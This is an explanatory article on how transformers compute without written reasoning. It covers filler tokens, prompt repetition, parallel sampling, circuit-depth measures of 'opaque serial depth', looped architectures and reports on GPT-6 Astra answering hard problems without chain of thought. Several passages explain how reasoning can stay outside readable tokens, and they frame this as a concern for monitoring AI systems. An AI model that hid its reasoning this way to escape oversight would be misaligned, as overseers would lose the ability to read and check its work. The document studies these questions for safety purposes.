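In smaller models, the best results came from giving the lookup table 20 to 25 per cent of the parameters inactive for any one token. Performance fell when the table was given most of them. A table keyed by three tokens can help identify a person, such as a princess, but it can't look up an answer that depends on the whole prompt.

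### Chess without search

Chess is a harder test, because the best move depends on the whole board and programs normally find it by search. Ruoss and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, trained transformers to imitate Stockfish 16, one of the strongest chess programs, without explicit search. The training data contained about 15 billion Stockfish evaluations of moves in positions from ten million games. The largest model had 16 layers and 270 million parameters. To play, it scores each legal move and plays the one with the highest score.

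This model reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against humans on the website Lichess, which is grandmaster level. It must have learned patterns that carry over to new positions, because it could not have played this well from memory alone. Chess has about 10⁴⁴ legal positions, and most games soon reach positions that no one has recorded.

Its rating against other programs was much lower, at 2299. The two ratings come from different groups of opponents, and humans often resign lost positions that a program would keep playing. The model also can't tell when a position has already occurred twice, because its input shows only the current board, so it may allow a draw by repetition. In an overwhelming position, it can rate several moves as certain wins and may switch between plans without ever finishing the game. The researchers worked around this by having Stockfish choose among such moves,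 which brings back a little search.

*Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) gives examples of what a 240-million-parameter network can do without search. In one position, the network finds the only move that holds a fortress (a defensive set-up that the stronger side can't break) and correctly evaluates the game as drawn. Ordinary search often misses fortresses because looking a few moves further ahead never proves that the attacker will fail.

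In another position, the network advances a pawn to trap a rook, but it chooses a different move if one white pawn is missing. Its choice therefore depends on the detail that makes the trap work, not just on a general resemblance to other traps. This doesn't show whether the network recognizes the detail or calculates the consequences, since both would lead to the same move.

### Replacing a search and speeding it up

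Stockfish did the searching for Ruoss and colleagues' model in advance, making 15 billion judgements. At a twentieth of a second each, these would take about 24 years on one processor. Training compressed the results into weights, which the model reuses in every game. Repeated matrix squaring instead searches each graph when it receives it, in fewer steps than an ordinary search. It works on any graph of a given size, whether or not the graph resembles earlier ones.

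Changing the rules of chess would help distinguish search from the recall of stored answers. If knights moved in a new way, a search program could use the new move immediately, although it would judge the resulting positions poorly. A network that had stored the results of old searches would need new training data. Good performance on familiar kinds of problem doesn't show which method a network uses, and a trained network may well combine them.

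Recall generalizes when similar inputs tend to have similar answers and the training data covers the features that matter. In chess, a safe king and an extra rook are good in millions of positions. Phone numbers have no such pattern, so a model can store them but can't use them to predict the number for a new name.

Recall also fails when a small change to the input can change the answer and there are too many inputs to store. There are about 10³⁶⁸ possible graphs on 50 labelled nodes, and adding one edge can make the shortest path entirely different. A million training graphs are a negligible fraction of these, so a model can do well on new graphs only by learning a method. This may be why extra experts helped a lot with phone books but only a little with shortest paths.

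The strongest chess programs use stored judgement to guide a search. The stored judgement leaves fewer moves to consider in each position, but the program still has to play out each line in order.

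## Extra tokens and parallel samples as a form of width

Adding experts widens a network before training. A user can also widen the computation at inference by giving the model more token positions to compute on or by running it many times on the same prompt. Both methods take less time than a long chain of thought because the extra work runs in parallel.

### Why a dot adds no depth

A filler token is a token without content, such as a full stop or the next number in a count, placed between the question and the answer. Each position has its own vector, so a hundred full stops give the model a hundred more vectors to compute with.

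Suppose a model has 28 layers and the prompt ends in 100 dots. The dots add 2,800 layer computations, but a result still moves up one layer at a time, whichever positions it passes through, so the longest chain of dependent computations remains 28 layers.

A hundred chain-of-thought (CoT) tokens add as many operations as a hundred filler dots, but the CoT operations can form a single serial chain. Dots that the model generates return to the first layer, as CoT tokens do, but they carry no result because the next token would be a dot whatever the model had computed.

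The post *Filler tokens don't allow sequential reasoning* compares filler tokens to making the layers larger and chain of thought to adding layers. A reply points out that filler can still help with tasks that look serial. A step that doesn't fit into three layers at one position may fit if the model spreads it over many positions, which leaves more layers for later steps. Filler doesn't help if even the shortest possible chain of steps needs more layers than the network has.

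### What padding can compute

Theorists call filler tokens padding. The transformers that found paths in a graph with n³ padding tokens also needed extra layers. In *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) prove that transformers with a fixed number of layers and polynomially many padding tokens can solve exactly the problems in TC⁰. Earlier work had shown that such models can't solve problems outside TC⁰, and this paper shows that padding lets them solve every problem in it.

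The proof uses the fact that every problem in TC⁰ can be written as a logical formula about positions in the input, built from phrases such as "for some position" and "for most pairs of positions". If the formula has k variables and the input has n positions, there are n^k ways to assign positions to the variables, and each assignment gets its own padding token. Each layer evaluates one level of the formula for all the assignments at once, so the number of layers depends on how deeply the formula is nested and not on the length of the input.

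For example, the formula "some three numbers in this list add up to zero" has three variables, so for a list of 12 numbers the construction uses 12³ = 1,728 padding tokens, each testing one triple. With four variables and a 1,000-token prompt, it would use a trillion padding tokens.

Merrill and Sabharwal also prove that padded transformers can solve exactly the problems in NC if they can loop a block of layers a number of times that grows as any fixed power of log n. Padding and looping correspond to the width and depth of a circuit, respectively.

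Their model is slightly idealized, since its attention reads only the highest-scoring tokens. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) reports that the type of attention and the vector size matter little, as long as each position has enough memory to record its place in the text. Precision does matter, because padded transformers with a constant number of bits per number are only as powerful as fixed-depth circuits of AND and OR gates, which can't solve the odd-or-even problem at polynomial size.

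### Teaching a small model to use dots

Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, tested whether a model can learn to use filler. In their main task, which resembles the example above, the model gets a list of short digit strings and must decide whether it contains three whose digits add up to a multiple of ten in every place. The strings 10, 73 and 27 qualify, because their digits add up to 10 in both places.

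A model can divide this work among dots. Each dot adds one pair of items in one layer and looks for a third item that completes the triple in the next. The answer position then checks whether any dot found one. A list of 12 items has only 66 pairs, so this takes far fewer tokens than the general construction.

The model had 4 layers, vectors of 384 numbers and 34 million parameters. On lists of 12 items, it was 100 per cent accurate with dots and 66 per cent accurate without them, even though the version without dots trained for five times as many steps. On lists of six items, it could learn the task either way, which suggests that the longer lists required more computation than it could do at the existing positions.

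To learn to use the dots, the model needed training examples with the pair sums written out in place of the dots, in the same order for every problem. These made up half of the training data. When Pfau and colleagues trained only on dots, accuracy on lists of 14 items stayed at about 71 per cent, the same as without filler. They also tried written steps that each depended on the result of an earlier one, as in most human reasoning. In eight of nine training runs, the model learned nothing from these steps that it could transfer to dots.

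Pfau and colleagues also cite earlier tests in which filler tokens did not improve the performance of Claude 2 and GPT-3.5. Ordinary text contains mostly serial reasoning, so there was little reason to expect a language model to learn to use filler without special training.

### Large models that gain from filler

In December 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organization Redwood Research reported that recent models gain from filler without being trained to use it. On a set of easy competition mathematics problems, Claude Opus 4.5 answered 45 per cent correctly without CoT and 51 per cent with filler. Repeating the problem also helped. Older models showed no benefit from filler. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) reports that Greenblatt later found that 300 counting tokens raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 18 to 34 per cent on questions that combine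 three facts.

Two studies from July 2026 confirm the effect in other models and tasks. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) tested 13 models on 1,000 arithmetic problems with five to seven nested operations, modelled on Greenblatt's, and 1,000 multiplications of two four-digit numbers. The filler was a count from 1 to 100, about 200 tokens, and the prompt included ten solved examples with the same filler.

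| Model | Arithmetic, no filler | Arithmetic, filler | Multiplication, no filler | Multiplication, filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8% | 57.0% | 71.8% | 81.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.5% | 40.2% | 61.0% | 65.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0% | 61.7% | 96.0% | 97.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5% | 32.7% | 70.6% | 77.9% |
| GLM-5 | 11.9% | 13.4% | 42.2% | 39.2% |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.0% | 9.7% | 69.6% | 69.2% |

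The largest gain in the study, from 61.7 to 91.7 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6 on arithmetic, is unreliable. About 90 per cent of that model's outputs contained written reasoning despite the instructions. Baherwani and colleagues discarded those outputs, and the problems that remained were probably the easier ones. Opus 4.5 also wrote out its reasoning when it generated the count itself, and scored 67.4 per cent. Supplying the start of its answer almost eliminated the written reasoning and gave the 57.0 per cent in the table, but Opus 4.6 does not allow this.

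Brauer and colleagues found even larger gains from filler in two open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. One of their tasks is to solve a small system of equations. For example, given ab = 51 and da = 2ab − 21, the model must find 3da − 79. Reaching the answer, 164, takes four operations in sequence. Filler raised accuracy from 31 to 61 per cent in DeepSeek V3 and from 18 to 36 per cent in Kimi K2.

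Both models have about 60 layers, which is plenty for four operations, so filler probably doesn't help by adding depth. Brauer and colleagues used the models' final read-out to see which numbers appeared at each layer and position. Without filler, the intermediate results appeared one after another through the layers at the answer position. With 25 dots, they appeared in the same order of layers but were spread across the dots. When the model wrote out its reasoning, each result appeared just before the model wrote it. The comparison is visual and covers a single task, but the pattern is what one would expect if filler gives an ordinary forward pass more room for computation.

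### Is the model working on the problem?

Filler tokens could raise scores even if the model doesn't use them to compute the answer. *Meaningless Tokens, Meaningful Gains* (2025) attributes the benefit to a shift in the vectors of the meaningful tokens, which makes the important information easier to use. It reports that adjusting the vectors directly, without adding tokens, also improves reasoning.

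Some of Baherwani and colleagues' results support an explanation of this kind. When they gave Qwen3-235B multiplication problems without solved examples, adding a count raised accuracy from 57.3 to 60.9 per cent. Accuracy was still 60.7 per cent when they stopped the numbers in the count from attending to anything before the count, including the question. The model can't have been working on the multiplication at those positions, so the count must have helped in some other way.

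The choice of filler can also affect accuracy for reasons unrelated to the extra computation it allows. In Qwen3.5-397B, using a list of animals as filler reduced multiplication accuracy from 90.6 per cent to almost zero, because the model wrote long outputs instead of short answers.

But in other cases the filler positions do hold results that the answer depends on. Brauer and colleagues ran DeepSeek V3 on pairs of matched problems and replaced what attention had stored at the filler positions in one problem with what it had stored in the other. On questions that add a number to a remembered fact, the other problem's answer rose from 96th to 11th place among the model's predictions, and the model gave that answer 13 per cent of the time. On the equations, the other problem's answer rose from 236th to 15th place. A general shift in the vectors would not favour the other problem's answer.

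The effect of the filler's position supports the same conclusion. In Opus 4.5, repeating the word "pause" after the question improved performance by 8.9 percentage points on multiplication and 6.7 on arithmetic. Repeating it before the question improved multiplication by only 1.6 points and lowered arithmetic by 1.6.

Baherwani and colleagues suggest that filler tokens might let a model explore several candidate answers within one pass. After they trained Qwen3-235B by reinforcement learning with filler, it more often got at least one of eight samples right, but its accuracy on single samples hardly improved. They call the idea speculative because greater variety among the samples would produce the same pattern. The training also produced no lasting benefit from filler when they tested the model afterwards.

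### Repeating the question

A second copy of the question also gives the model extra positions, and every token in that copy can attend to the whole original prompt. Tokens in the first copy can't attend to later ones, so when a list of names comes before the question, the model processes the names without any information about the question.

Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025), in *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, tested the effect of repeating the prompt on seven models from early 2025 or before. Repetition significantly improved performance in 47 of 70 comparisons and never significantly reduced it. The largest gain was in finding the 25th name in a list of 50, where Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite rose from 21 to 97 per cent. Padding the prompt with full stops to the same length did not help, so these models gained from processing the prompt again rather than from the added length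 alone.

With step-by-step reasoning, repetition won only 5 of 28 comparisons and lost one. Leviathan and colleagues point out that reasoning models often begin by restating the question anyway.

Merrill and Sabharwal's proof uses an idealized version of the same trick. A model whose tokens attend only to earlier tokens can simulate one whose tokens attend in both directions if it has one block of padding per layer, each the same length as the input. Each block attends to the previous block's output from the layer below. A 28-layer model with a 100-token question would need 2,800 padding tokens but no extra layers.

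### Twenty right choices

Independent samples are a different way to add width. Suppose a solution needs 20 right choices in a row, and the model makes each one with probability 0.7. A single attempt succeeds with probability 0.7²⁰, or about 0.0008, so it takes about 870 samples to have an even chance of at least one success. A process that checks each choice and retries wrong ones before moving on needs an average of 20/0.7, or about 29, tries.

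The samples run at the same time, so they finish after 20 choices, while the checked process takes 29 tries one after another. Sampling is slightly faster but makes about 17,400 choices in total instead of 29. Doubling the length of the solution to 40 choices raises the number of samples from about 870 to about 1.1 million, but only doubles the number of checked tries to 57.

The comparison assumes a reliable check at every step, which is often unavailable. Suppose the check accepts every right choice but also lets through a tenth of the wrong ones. The probability that all 20 accepted choices are right is 43 per cent. If it lets through half of the wrong ones, the probability falls to 2 per cent, so the checked process would also have to run many times to succeed.

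Sampling also needs a check, but only at the end, to recognize the successful attempt. A majority vote can't replace this check here because, on average, fewer than one of the 870 attempts is right, which makes the right answer very unlikely to be the most common.

With a reliable check, width can also help at each step. If the model tries five candidates in parallel for each choice and keeps one that passes, it has a 95 per cent chance of completing all 20 choices. This takes 100 tries in 20 rounds, plus the time for the checks. Independent samples waste computation because, if the model goes wrong at the second choice, it still makes the remaining 18.

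### One long chain or many short ones

*Let Me Think!* (Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues, 2025) studied a graph task with the same structure. Each graph has a series of junctions, connected by a short route and a longer one, with a dead end branching off. The model must identify which of two destinations is connected to the start.

They trained small four-layer transformers on different kinds of written search. Models trained on shortest paths could not identify the short route, so they effectively guessed. Three unexplored paths leave the first junction and four leave each later one, including the other route back to the previous junction. With five junctions, a random search follows the shortest path with probability 1/(3 × 4⁴), or 1 in 768, and these models' measured success rate was 0.0 per cent. A model trained to write out a depth-first search, including its wrong turns, solved every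 graph.

With three junctions, the success rate of repeated sampling closely followed the guessing formula, which predicts an even chance of success after about 33 samples. With five junctions, the formula predicts about 530. The models trained on shortest paths were at a disadvantage because they had never seen a wrong turn. But Mirtaheri and colleagues also cut the depth-first model's chains short and sampled it many times. For any fixed total number of tokens, fewer and longer chains did better.

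They also prove two limits. A vote over polynomially many chains of fixed length can still be computed in TC⁰, so it does no better than guessing on graph connectivity in general, provided that connectivity lies outside TC⁰. The second limit applies to searches that can only query the neighbours of nodes they have already reached. Suppose the longer route between junctions is twice the length of the short one. A single search almost always succeeds if its number of queries is slightly more than twice the number of edges in the shortest path. If each search is limited to slightly fewer than one and a half times that number of edges, a majority vote needs a number of searches that grows exponentially with the number of junctions. Chains of thought plausibly search this way, but nobody has proved it.

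Three reasoning models with 32 billion parameters showed a similar pattern on a small version of the task. They needed roughly a thousand tokens to do better than guessing, partly because they used many of those tokens to describe their approach. Voting over several chains helped only after that point.

Reinforcement learning also led models towards longer chains. Mirtaheri and colleagues repeatedly trained a model on its own successful searches of three-junction graphs. After four rounds, the share of searches that correctly traced a route to a destination rose from 21 to 92 per cent. The searches also became longer, and the model learned to backtrack, although its original training examples contained no backtracking.

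### Where parallel samples compete

Results on other tasks are more mixed. *L1* (2025), a study of models trained to control the length of their reasoning, found that majority voting was almost always worse than a longer chain with the same total number of tokens. Voting still improved every reasoning model tested, in some cases by more than 10 per cent.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) tested Gemma 3 models on carrying out long series of steps. At each turn, it sampled enough answers without chain of thought (CoT) to match the number of tokens CoT would use. Voting over these answers helped only slightly, while CoT helped a great deal. The paper contrasts this with earlier findings that parallel samples are highly competitive in mathematics and common-sense reasoning. Voting likely works in mathematics partly because different correct solutions often reach the same answer while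 mistakes lead to many different ones, so the right answer can win even when most samples are wrong.

Longer chains can also reduce accuracy. *Re²* (2026) reports that when a model answers the same problem several times, the longer responses tend to be less accurate, and that the quality of the early reasoning strongly affects the result. This doesn't prove that length causes mistakes, because a model may write more when it is already failing to solve the problem. But the paper found cases in which continuing from the opening part of a wrong response succeeded clearly less often than starting from scratch. It proposes training a model to abandon an unpromising attempt and begin again, which gives some of the benefit of independent samples within a single serial process.

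Mirtaheri and colleagues also expect parallel samples to become a better use of computation than longer chains once each chain is long enough, because lengthening it further brings diminishing returns. The calculation with 20 choices shows how quickly this can happen. If better reasoning raises the probability of each right choice from 0.7 to 0.95, a single attempt succeeds 36 per cent of the time, and at least one of five attempts succeeds 89 per cent of the time.

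## Depth and width of frontier models, and what they solve without written steps

Extra tokens and samples widen a computation while a model runs, but the developer fixes the number of layers in each forward pass beforehand. If developers have made frontier models wider and sparser while keeping depth nearly constant, then longer chains of computation can't explain most of what those models have newly learned to solve in one pass.

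The layer counts of some well-known models fit that picture. GPT-3, from 2020, has 96 layers. DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, two later mixture-of-experts models, have about 60 each, and according to Sheffield and colleagues the newer DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 61. The depth of the strongest closed models is harder to judge because companies such as OpenAI keep their designs secret.

### Counting steps instead of layers

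The number of layers is an imprecise measure of depth, because some designers would count a normalization step as a separate layer, and attention takes more steps than a simple feed-forward block. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore count elementary operations. They define opaque serial depth as the length of the longest chain of operations a system can run between one readable result and the next. Every token an ordinary language model produces is readable, so a ten-page solution has the same opaque serial depth as a single forward pass.

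Each simple operation on one or two numbers counts as one step, so adding n numbers in parallel pairs takes log₂ n steps, rounded up. Strictly, a network's depth is that of the shallowest circuit that computes the same function, which nobody can realistically find for a large model. But any circuit that computes the function gives an upper bound on this depth, and the network's own design describes one.

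The limit on circuit size, which excludes lookup tables, matters most for models that reason by feeding vectors back into themselves. With enough repetitions, such a model's chain of steps would be much deeper than a lookup table of all its answers. Without the limit, the model would therefore count as shallow despite its serial work.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated bounds by hand for Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google, at the longest input each model accepts. They also wrote a program that calculates the bounds automatically. Its results are 27 to 29 per cent higher than the hand calculations because it misses shortcuts, such as folding the addition of a constant into a sum that the network computes anyway.

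| Model | Counted by hand | Counted automatically |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 4,490 | 5,728 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6,206 | 7,958 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8,754 | 11,268 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11,662 | 14,856 |

The largest model has about 27 times as many parameters as the smallest, but its bound is only 2.6 times as high. The length of the text hardly affects the bound, since doubling the length adds only 20 steps for the largest model.

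To see how sparsity affects depth, they ran the program on an expert model with 91 billion parameters, 11 billion of them active. It gave a depth of 4,096, against 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B. From this they conclude that expert models are probably shallower than dense ones, but the two models differ in more than sparsity. The expert model has only 28 layers and vectors of 2,048 numbers, and they calculated its depth for 512 tokens of text instead of Gemma's 131,072. By the hand formula, the shorter text would save Gemma only 128 steps, so most of the gap probably comes from the number of layers. Sparsity makes a model shallower only if its developer uses it to reduce the number of layers. The dense and expert models that Cheng and colleagues compared both have 30 layers, so they would have almost the same depth.

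### What doubling the width adds

Sheffield and colleagues, a group at Redwood Research, first published their own version of the measure in September 2026. Their circuits use more powerful gates, which can compute any function of two 32-bit numbers. One gate can therefore multiply two inputs by their weights, add the products and apply the non-linear function. Gemma's numbers have only 16 bits, so two of them also fit into each input. In a layer of Gemma 3 1B where attention covers the last 512 tokens, the count goes as follows:

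- 10 steps turn a vector of 1,152 numbers into the vectors that attention compares and mixes.
- 9 steps compute the relevance scores.
- 13 steps convert the scores into shares and average the earlier positions accordingly.
- 13 steps combine the results of the attention heads and add them to the layer's input.
- 28 steps run the feed-forward block.

That makes 73 steps for each of the model's 22 layers of this kind. The four layers whose attention covers the whole text take 79 steps each, and choosing the output token takes another 32, for a total of 1,954. Brown-Cohen and colleagues get 4,490 for the same model, so a depth figure means little without its counting rules. For this reason, Sheffield and colleagues suggest that a company with a secret design should report its model's depth as a multiple of a public model's, counting both by the same rules.

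For a standard transformer, they give the approximation

depth ≈ L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)

where L is the number of layers, d the size of the vector and S the number of tokens. The vector size appears four times because each layer adds up long lists of products about four times, and the length of each list is proportional to d. The log₂ S comes from averaging over the text in attention. For Gemma 3 1B the formula gives 1,976, close to the detailed count.

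A model with 100 layers and vectors of 8,192 numbers, processing a text of 2²⁰ (about a million) tokens, takes 52 + 20 + 17 = 89 steps per layer, or 8,900 in total. Doubling the vector to 16,384 numbers raises the total to 9,300, an increase of 4.5 per cent. Doubling the number of layers instead raises it to 17,800. Reaching 17,800 through width alone would require vectors of more than 34 billion numbers.

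Even the 4.5 per cent figure overstates how much width adds to serial reasoning, because the additional steps only add up longer lists. Unlike an additional layer, they don't give the network another chance to act on an intermediate result.

### A doubling every three to four years

Across open models, Sheffield and colleagues find that depth grows roughly as the number of active parameters to the power 0.26. Doubling the active parameters goes with about 20 per cent more depth, and multiplying them by ten with about 1.8 times the depth. In a dense transformer, the number of weights is roughly proportional to the number of layers times the square of the vector size, so the tenfold larger model would have vectors about 2.3 times as long. Most of the growth goes into width, but depth grows enough that "nearly constant depth" is a little too strong as a general rule.

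They use this exponent to project how fast depth will increase. According to a well-known 2022 result, training is most efficient when the training data grows in proportion to the active parameters. Training computation is roughly proportional to their product, so active parameters should grow as its square root and depth as about its eighth root. Doubling the depth then takes about 256 (2⁸) times as much training computation. Training computation for frontier models has grown about fivefold a year, so depth should double every three to four years.

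Open models have gained depth even more slowly than this. Sheffield and colleagues see little growth in these models' depth since GPT-4 in 2023, apart from the very recent Kimi K3, probably because developers have put much of the added capacity into experts that any one token doesn't use. The projection depends on an exponent fitted to past designs, and Sheffield and colleagues allow that adding depth somewhat faster may become worthwhile.

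Two models are deeper than their layer counts suggest. One of them, Kimi K3, uses a form of attention that keeps a running memory and updates it at every token. A circuit can combine these updates in parallel, much as a transformer can merge a series of rearrangements in pairs, so the added depth grows only as a power of the logarithm of the text's length. If the updates were made one at a time, it would grow in proportion to the length. Sheffield and colleagues consider the added depth real but less worrying than the same depth in stacked layers.

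Much of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's step count comes from a routine that repeatedly rescales a small table of numbers. Each of the 61 layers runs the routine twice, taking about 100 steps each time, for a total of about 12,200. Sheffield and colleagues call this a flaw in their definition, because the routine takes in only 16 numbers and has no trained weights, so it can't do meaningful reasoning. They also report that ignoring it shortens the longest chain by only 25 per cent. No open model that reasons in text exceeds 17,000 steps on their measure, so removing 12,200 steps would shorten the chain by more than 70 per cent if no other long chain ran alongside these routines. There must therefore be another such chain, but they don't explain what it does.

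### What counts as readable

Both ways of counting depend on which intermediate results a person can read. Sheffield and colleagues count a token as readable if the model learned its meaning from human text, code or images before other training began. They also require that developers added no new tokens without a human meaning, and that training did not send an error signal back through the token as if it were another layer.

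Under these rules, Coconut gets deeper with every thought because it feeds its final vector back in as the next input, so a thousand thoughts make it a thousand times as deep as one forward pass. Soft Thinking's weighted mixtures of tokens also count as unreadable. A memory that stores notes as text adds no depth, but one that stores vectors does, because a model could keep working on the same vectors from one session to the next.

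A chain of thought counts as readable here even if training has gradually turned it into gibberish. The definition is deliberately this broad so that a company can calculate a model's depth before training it. A low depth therefore shows only that the model must pass its longer reasoning through tokens, not that anyone can understand them.

### Looped models and the reports about Astra

A looped model runs more layers than it stores, so its depth is hard to infer from its size. Raschka, who writes about the design of language models, describes two open examples in an article from September 2026. The table compares them with two models that run each layer once.

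| Model | Layers stored | Passes | Layers run in sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 96 | 1 | 96 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 61 | 1 | 61 |
| Nanbeige4.2-3B | 22 | 2 | 44 |
| Ouro-Thinking 2.6B | 48 | 4 | 192 |

Ouro has 2.6 billion parameters but runs twice as many layers in sequence as GPT-3. Nanbeige's developers stopped at two passes because a third brought only small gains, slowed training and made it less stable.

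In early September 2026, The Information reported that OpenAI had used looping, also called recurrent depth, in GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI has not confirmed this. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model could make future…*, describes the report and writes that several safety researchers were worried less about Astra itself than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further.

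Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied on X that the computation graphs of OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, have a depth "within a factor of two of GPT-4". *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, a post from the same week, quotes his reply.

This rules out a model that loops hundreds of times for each token, but it doesn't establish Astra's depth. OpenAI has never published GPT-4's depth. The comparison also leaves out the models released between GPT-4 and Astra, which may have been shallower than GPT-4. Sheffield and colleagues think Astra could be two or three times as deep as OpenAI's best earlier models. Raschka considers looping highly likely but points out that a model with twice as many ordinary layers would fit the statement equally well. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* guesses that Astra makes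 three or four passes, assuming a single pass is somewhat shallower than GPT-4.

Looping lengthens a transformer's computation between one token and the next, and the model can still write a chain of thought, as Raschka says Astra does. Kahn's claim that a looped transformer's only output in natural language is its final answer therefore isn't true of looped models in general. Two passes through 32 layers give an ordinary looped model no more serial steps than 64 separate layers would.

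A developer can add passes after training but can't add layers. Huginn, a research model, was trained with up to 32 passes and could make good use of 64. Sheffield and colleagues also warn about a variant in which later passes share their stored attention results with earlier ones. Information could then move from a late pass at one token to an early pass at the next, so the depth would grow with every token, whatever the number of passes. Nanbeige's developers tried sharing these results to save memory and found that the model performed worse.

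### How long a task without writing

Semafor's *Astra kicks off AI monitoring debate* (2026) quotes Ryan Greenblatt as writing that Astra seems to solve hard competition mathematics "entirely in its head". One way to measure this ability is a time horizon, which is how long humans take to do tasks that a model completes 50% of the time. *Think Fast* (Gould et al., June 2026) estimated time horizons for models answering without chain of thought, and *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* (September 2026) applied the same tests to Astra.

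The main set has 31 benchmarks with short answers, from arithmetic and chess puzzles to spotting sabotage in another model's actions. Astra was instructed to give its answer as the first token, and the system reported no hidden reasoning tokens. Each question has an estimate of how long a person needs to answer it. The method corrects the scores for guessing, gives every benchmark equal weight and fits an S-shaped curve of success rate against human time. The horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50 per cent.

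GPT-5.5 had a horizon of 3.0 minutes by this method, with a 95 per cent interval from 50 seconds to 62 minutes. Horizons had been doubling about once a year. Gould and colleagues' median forecast was that they could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and would reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

Astra scored at least 98 per cent on 10 benchmarks, so it failed too few questions to show the limits of its abilities. The estimate depends heavily on how the analysis handles these scores.

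| Benchmarks in the fit | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| All 31 as they stand | 2.5 hours |
| All 31, plus 10 imaginary ones with tasks of 2 to 96 hours that Astra always fails | 19 minutes |
| Only those on which Astra's success still varies | 9 minutes |

The post estimates 8 minutes to an hour, and probably 15 to 40 minutes. It says this agrees with an estimate of 30 minutes by the UK's AI Security Institute, which used only mathematics. One reader objected to the imaginary benchmarks because the fitted curve predicts that Astra would pass some of them. The reply was that Astra already fails many puzzles that take people a few minutes, so success on puzzles that take days is hard to believe. That reply is reasonable, but it means the 19-minute figure rests partly on an assumption.

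The leap looks smaller in other figures from the same post. At an 80 per cent success rate, Astra's horizon is only a minute or two under either of the first two fits. Sixteen benchmarks are informative enough to estimate a separate horizon for each, and the median is two to three minutes, about the same as GPT-5.5's overall horizon. That median is probably too low because it leaves out everything Astra has mastered.

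Accuracy on the same questions is a better way to compare the two models because it doesn't require a curve. Across 37 benchmarks, including six with longer answers, Astra did at least as well as GPT-5.5 on 33 and scored 19.5 percentage points higher on average. The table shows some of the benchmarks that involve several steps.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Chains of look-ups | 63% | 100% |
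| Questions about cause and effect | 44% | 100% |
| ARC-AGI-1 (abstract grid puzzles) | 28% | 92% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (harder grid puzzles) | 1% | 55% |
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% |
| Chess puzzles | 34% | 78% |
| Tower of London (planning moves) | 37% | 70% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
| KenKen (number grids with arithmetic) | 3% | 15% |

Part of the difference may come from the prompt, because Astra received a new one that helped it answer without written reasoning. The new prompt is unlikely to explain the whole rise from 1 to 55 per cent.

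Astra's gains are consistent with it having become much better at searches that allow shortcuts and only a little better at those that don't. It followed chains of up to ten look-ups without a mistake, but if the links are in the prompt, such chains can be shortened by doubling, which needs only four rounds for ten links. A strong chess move can come from recognizing a pattern, as chess networks that play without search demonstrate. In Sudoku and KenKen, filling one cell often depends on having filled another, and the gains on these were among the smallest on any of the puzzles. However, two kinds of puzzle are thin evidence, and the tests were not designed to separate the two kinds of search.

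### Questions with several hops

Human working time is a poor measure of how many serial steps a problem requires. A competition problem may take a person half an hour because the right trick is hard to find, while a model that knows the trick may need only a short calculation. Multi-hop questions, in which each answer leads to the next question, measure the number of serial steps more directly.

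In September 2026, Subramani compared Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, on 24 prompts. He ran each prompt at least 20 times per model and checked that neither used reasoning tokens. One question is which chemical element has an atomic number equal to the number of letters in the surname of the inventor Belgrade's airport is named after. Other versions describe the city instead of naming it, so the model must first identify the city.

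| Starting point of the question | Steps to the answer | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 3 | 30% | 100% |
| The last capital downstream on the Danube | 4 | 0% | 70% |
| The same, on the longest river through Ulm | 5 | 4% | 62% |
| The same, with Ulm given as Einstein's birthplace | 6 | 0% | 20% |

Based on all his prompts, Subramani estimates Astra's limit at roughly four to five hops when some of the facts are rare, and Sol's at two to three. He calls the study unsystematic and gives no error bars. The lower percentages are also hard to interpret because most surnames have between four and nine letters, so a model that lost track of the chain could still sometimes name the right element.

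He estimates that a person who knew all the facts could answer even the longest of these questions in under two minutes. Astra usually fails the longest one, although its estimated horizon is several times longer than that. Neither model ever decoded a short message in an unfamiliar cipher when given one worked example.

Six steps are few compared with the dozens of layers in a large model, so running out of layers can't be the whole explanation. The position of stored facts may matter more. If the weights that recall which airport serves a city sit in layer 20, but the model identifies the city only at layer 30, it has already passed the layer that could supply the airport. Subramani suggests that looping helps because a second pass runs the earlier layers again with the city already identified. Looping also returns the whole vector to the first layer, and that vector carries much more information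 than a single token would.

### What could explain the gains

The simplest explanation is that Astra is deeper than its predecessors. Among open models, horizons without chain of thought doubled for every 1.3-fold increase in the number of layers, according to *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?*. At that rate, doubling the depth would multiply the horizon by about six, raising GPT-5.5's from 3 minutes to 19, and tripling the depth would raise it to 55 minutes. Greater depth could therefore have produced the entire jump even if Astra's depth is "within a factor of two of GPT-4".

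The 1.3 figure is weak evidence, however. The post lists several confounding factors, and deeper models usually have more parameters and training. According to the post, additional passes through the same layers would probably do less than additional layers. The match with Astra's horizon may well be a coincidence, particularly as both horizons are so uncertain.

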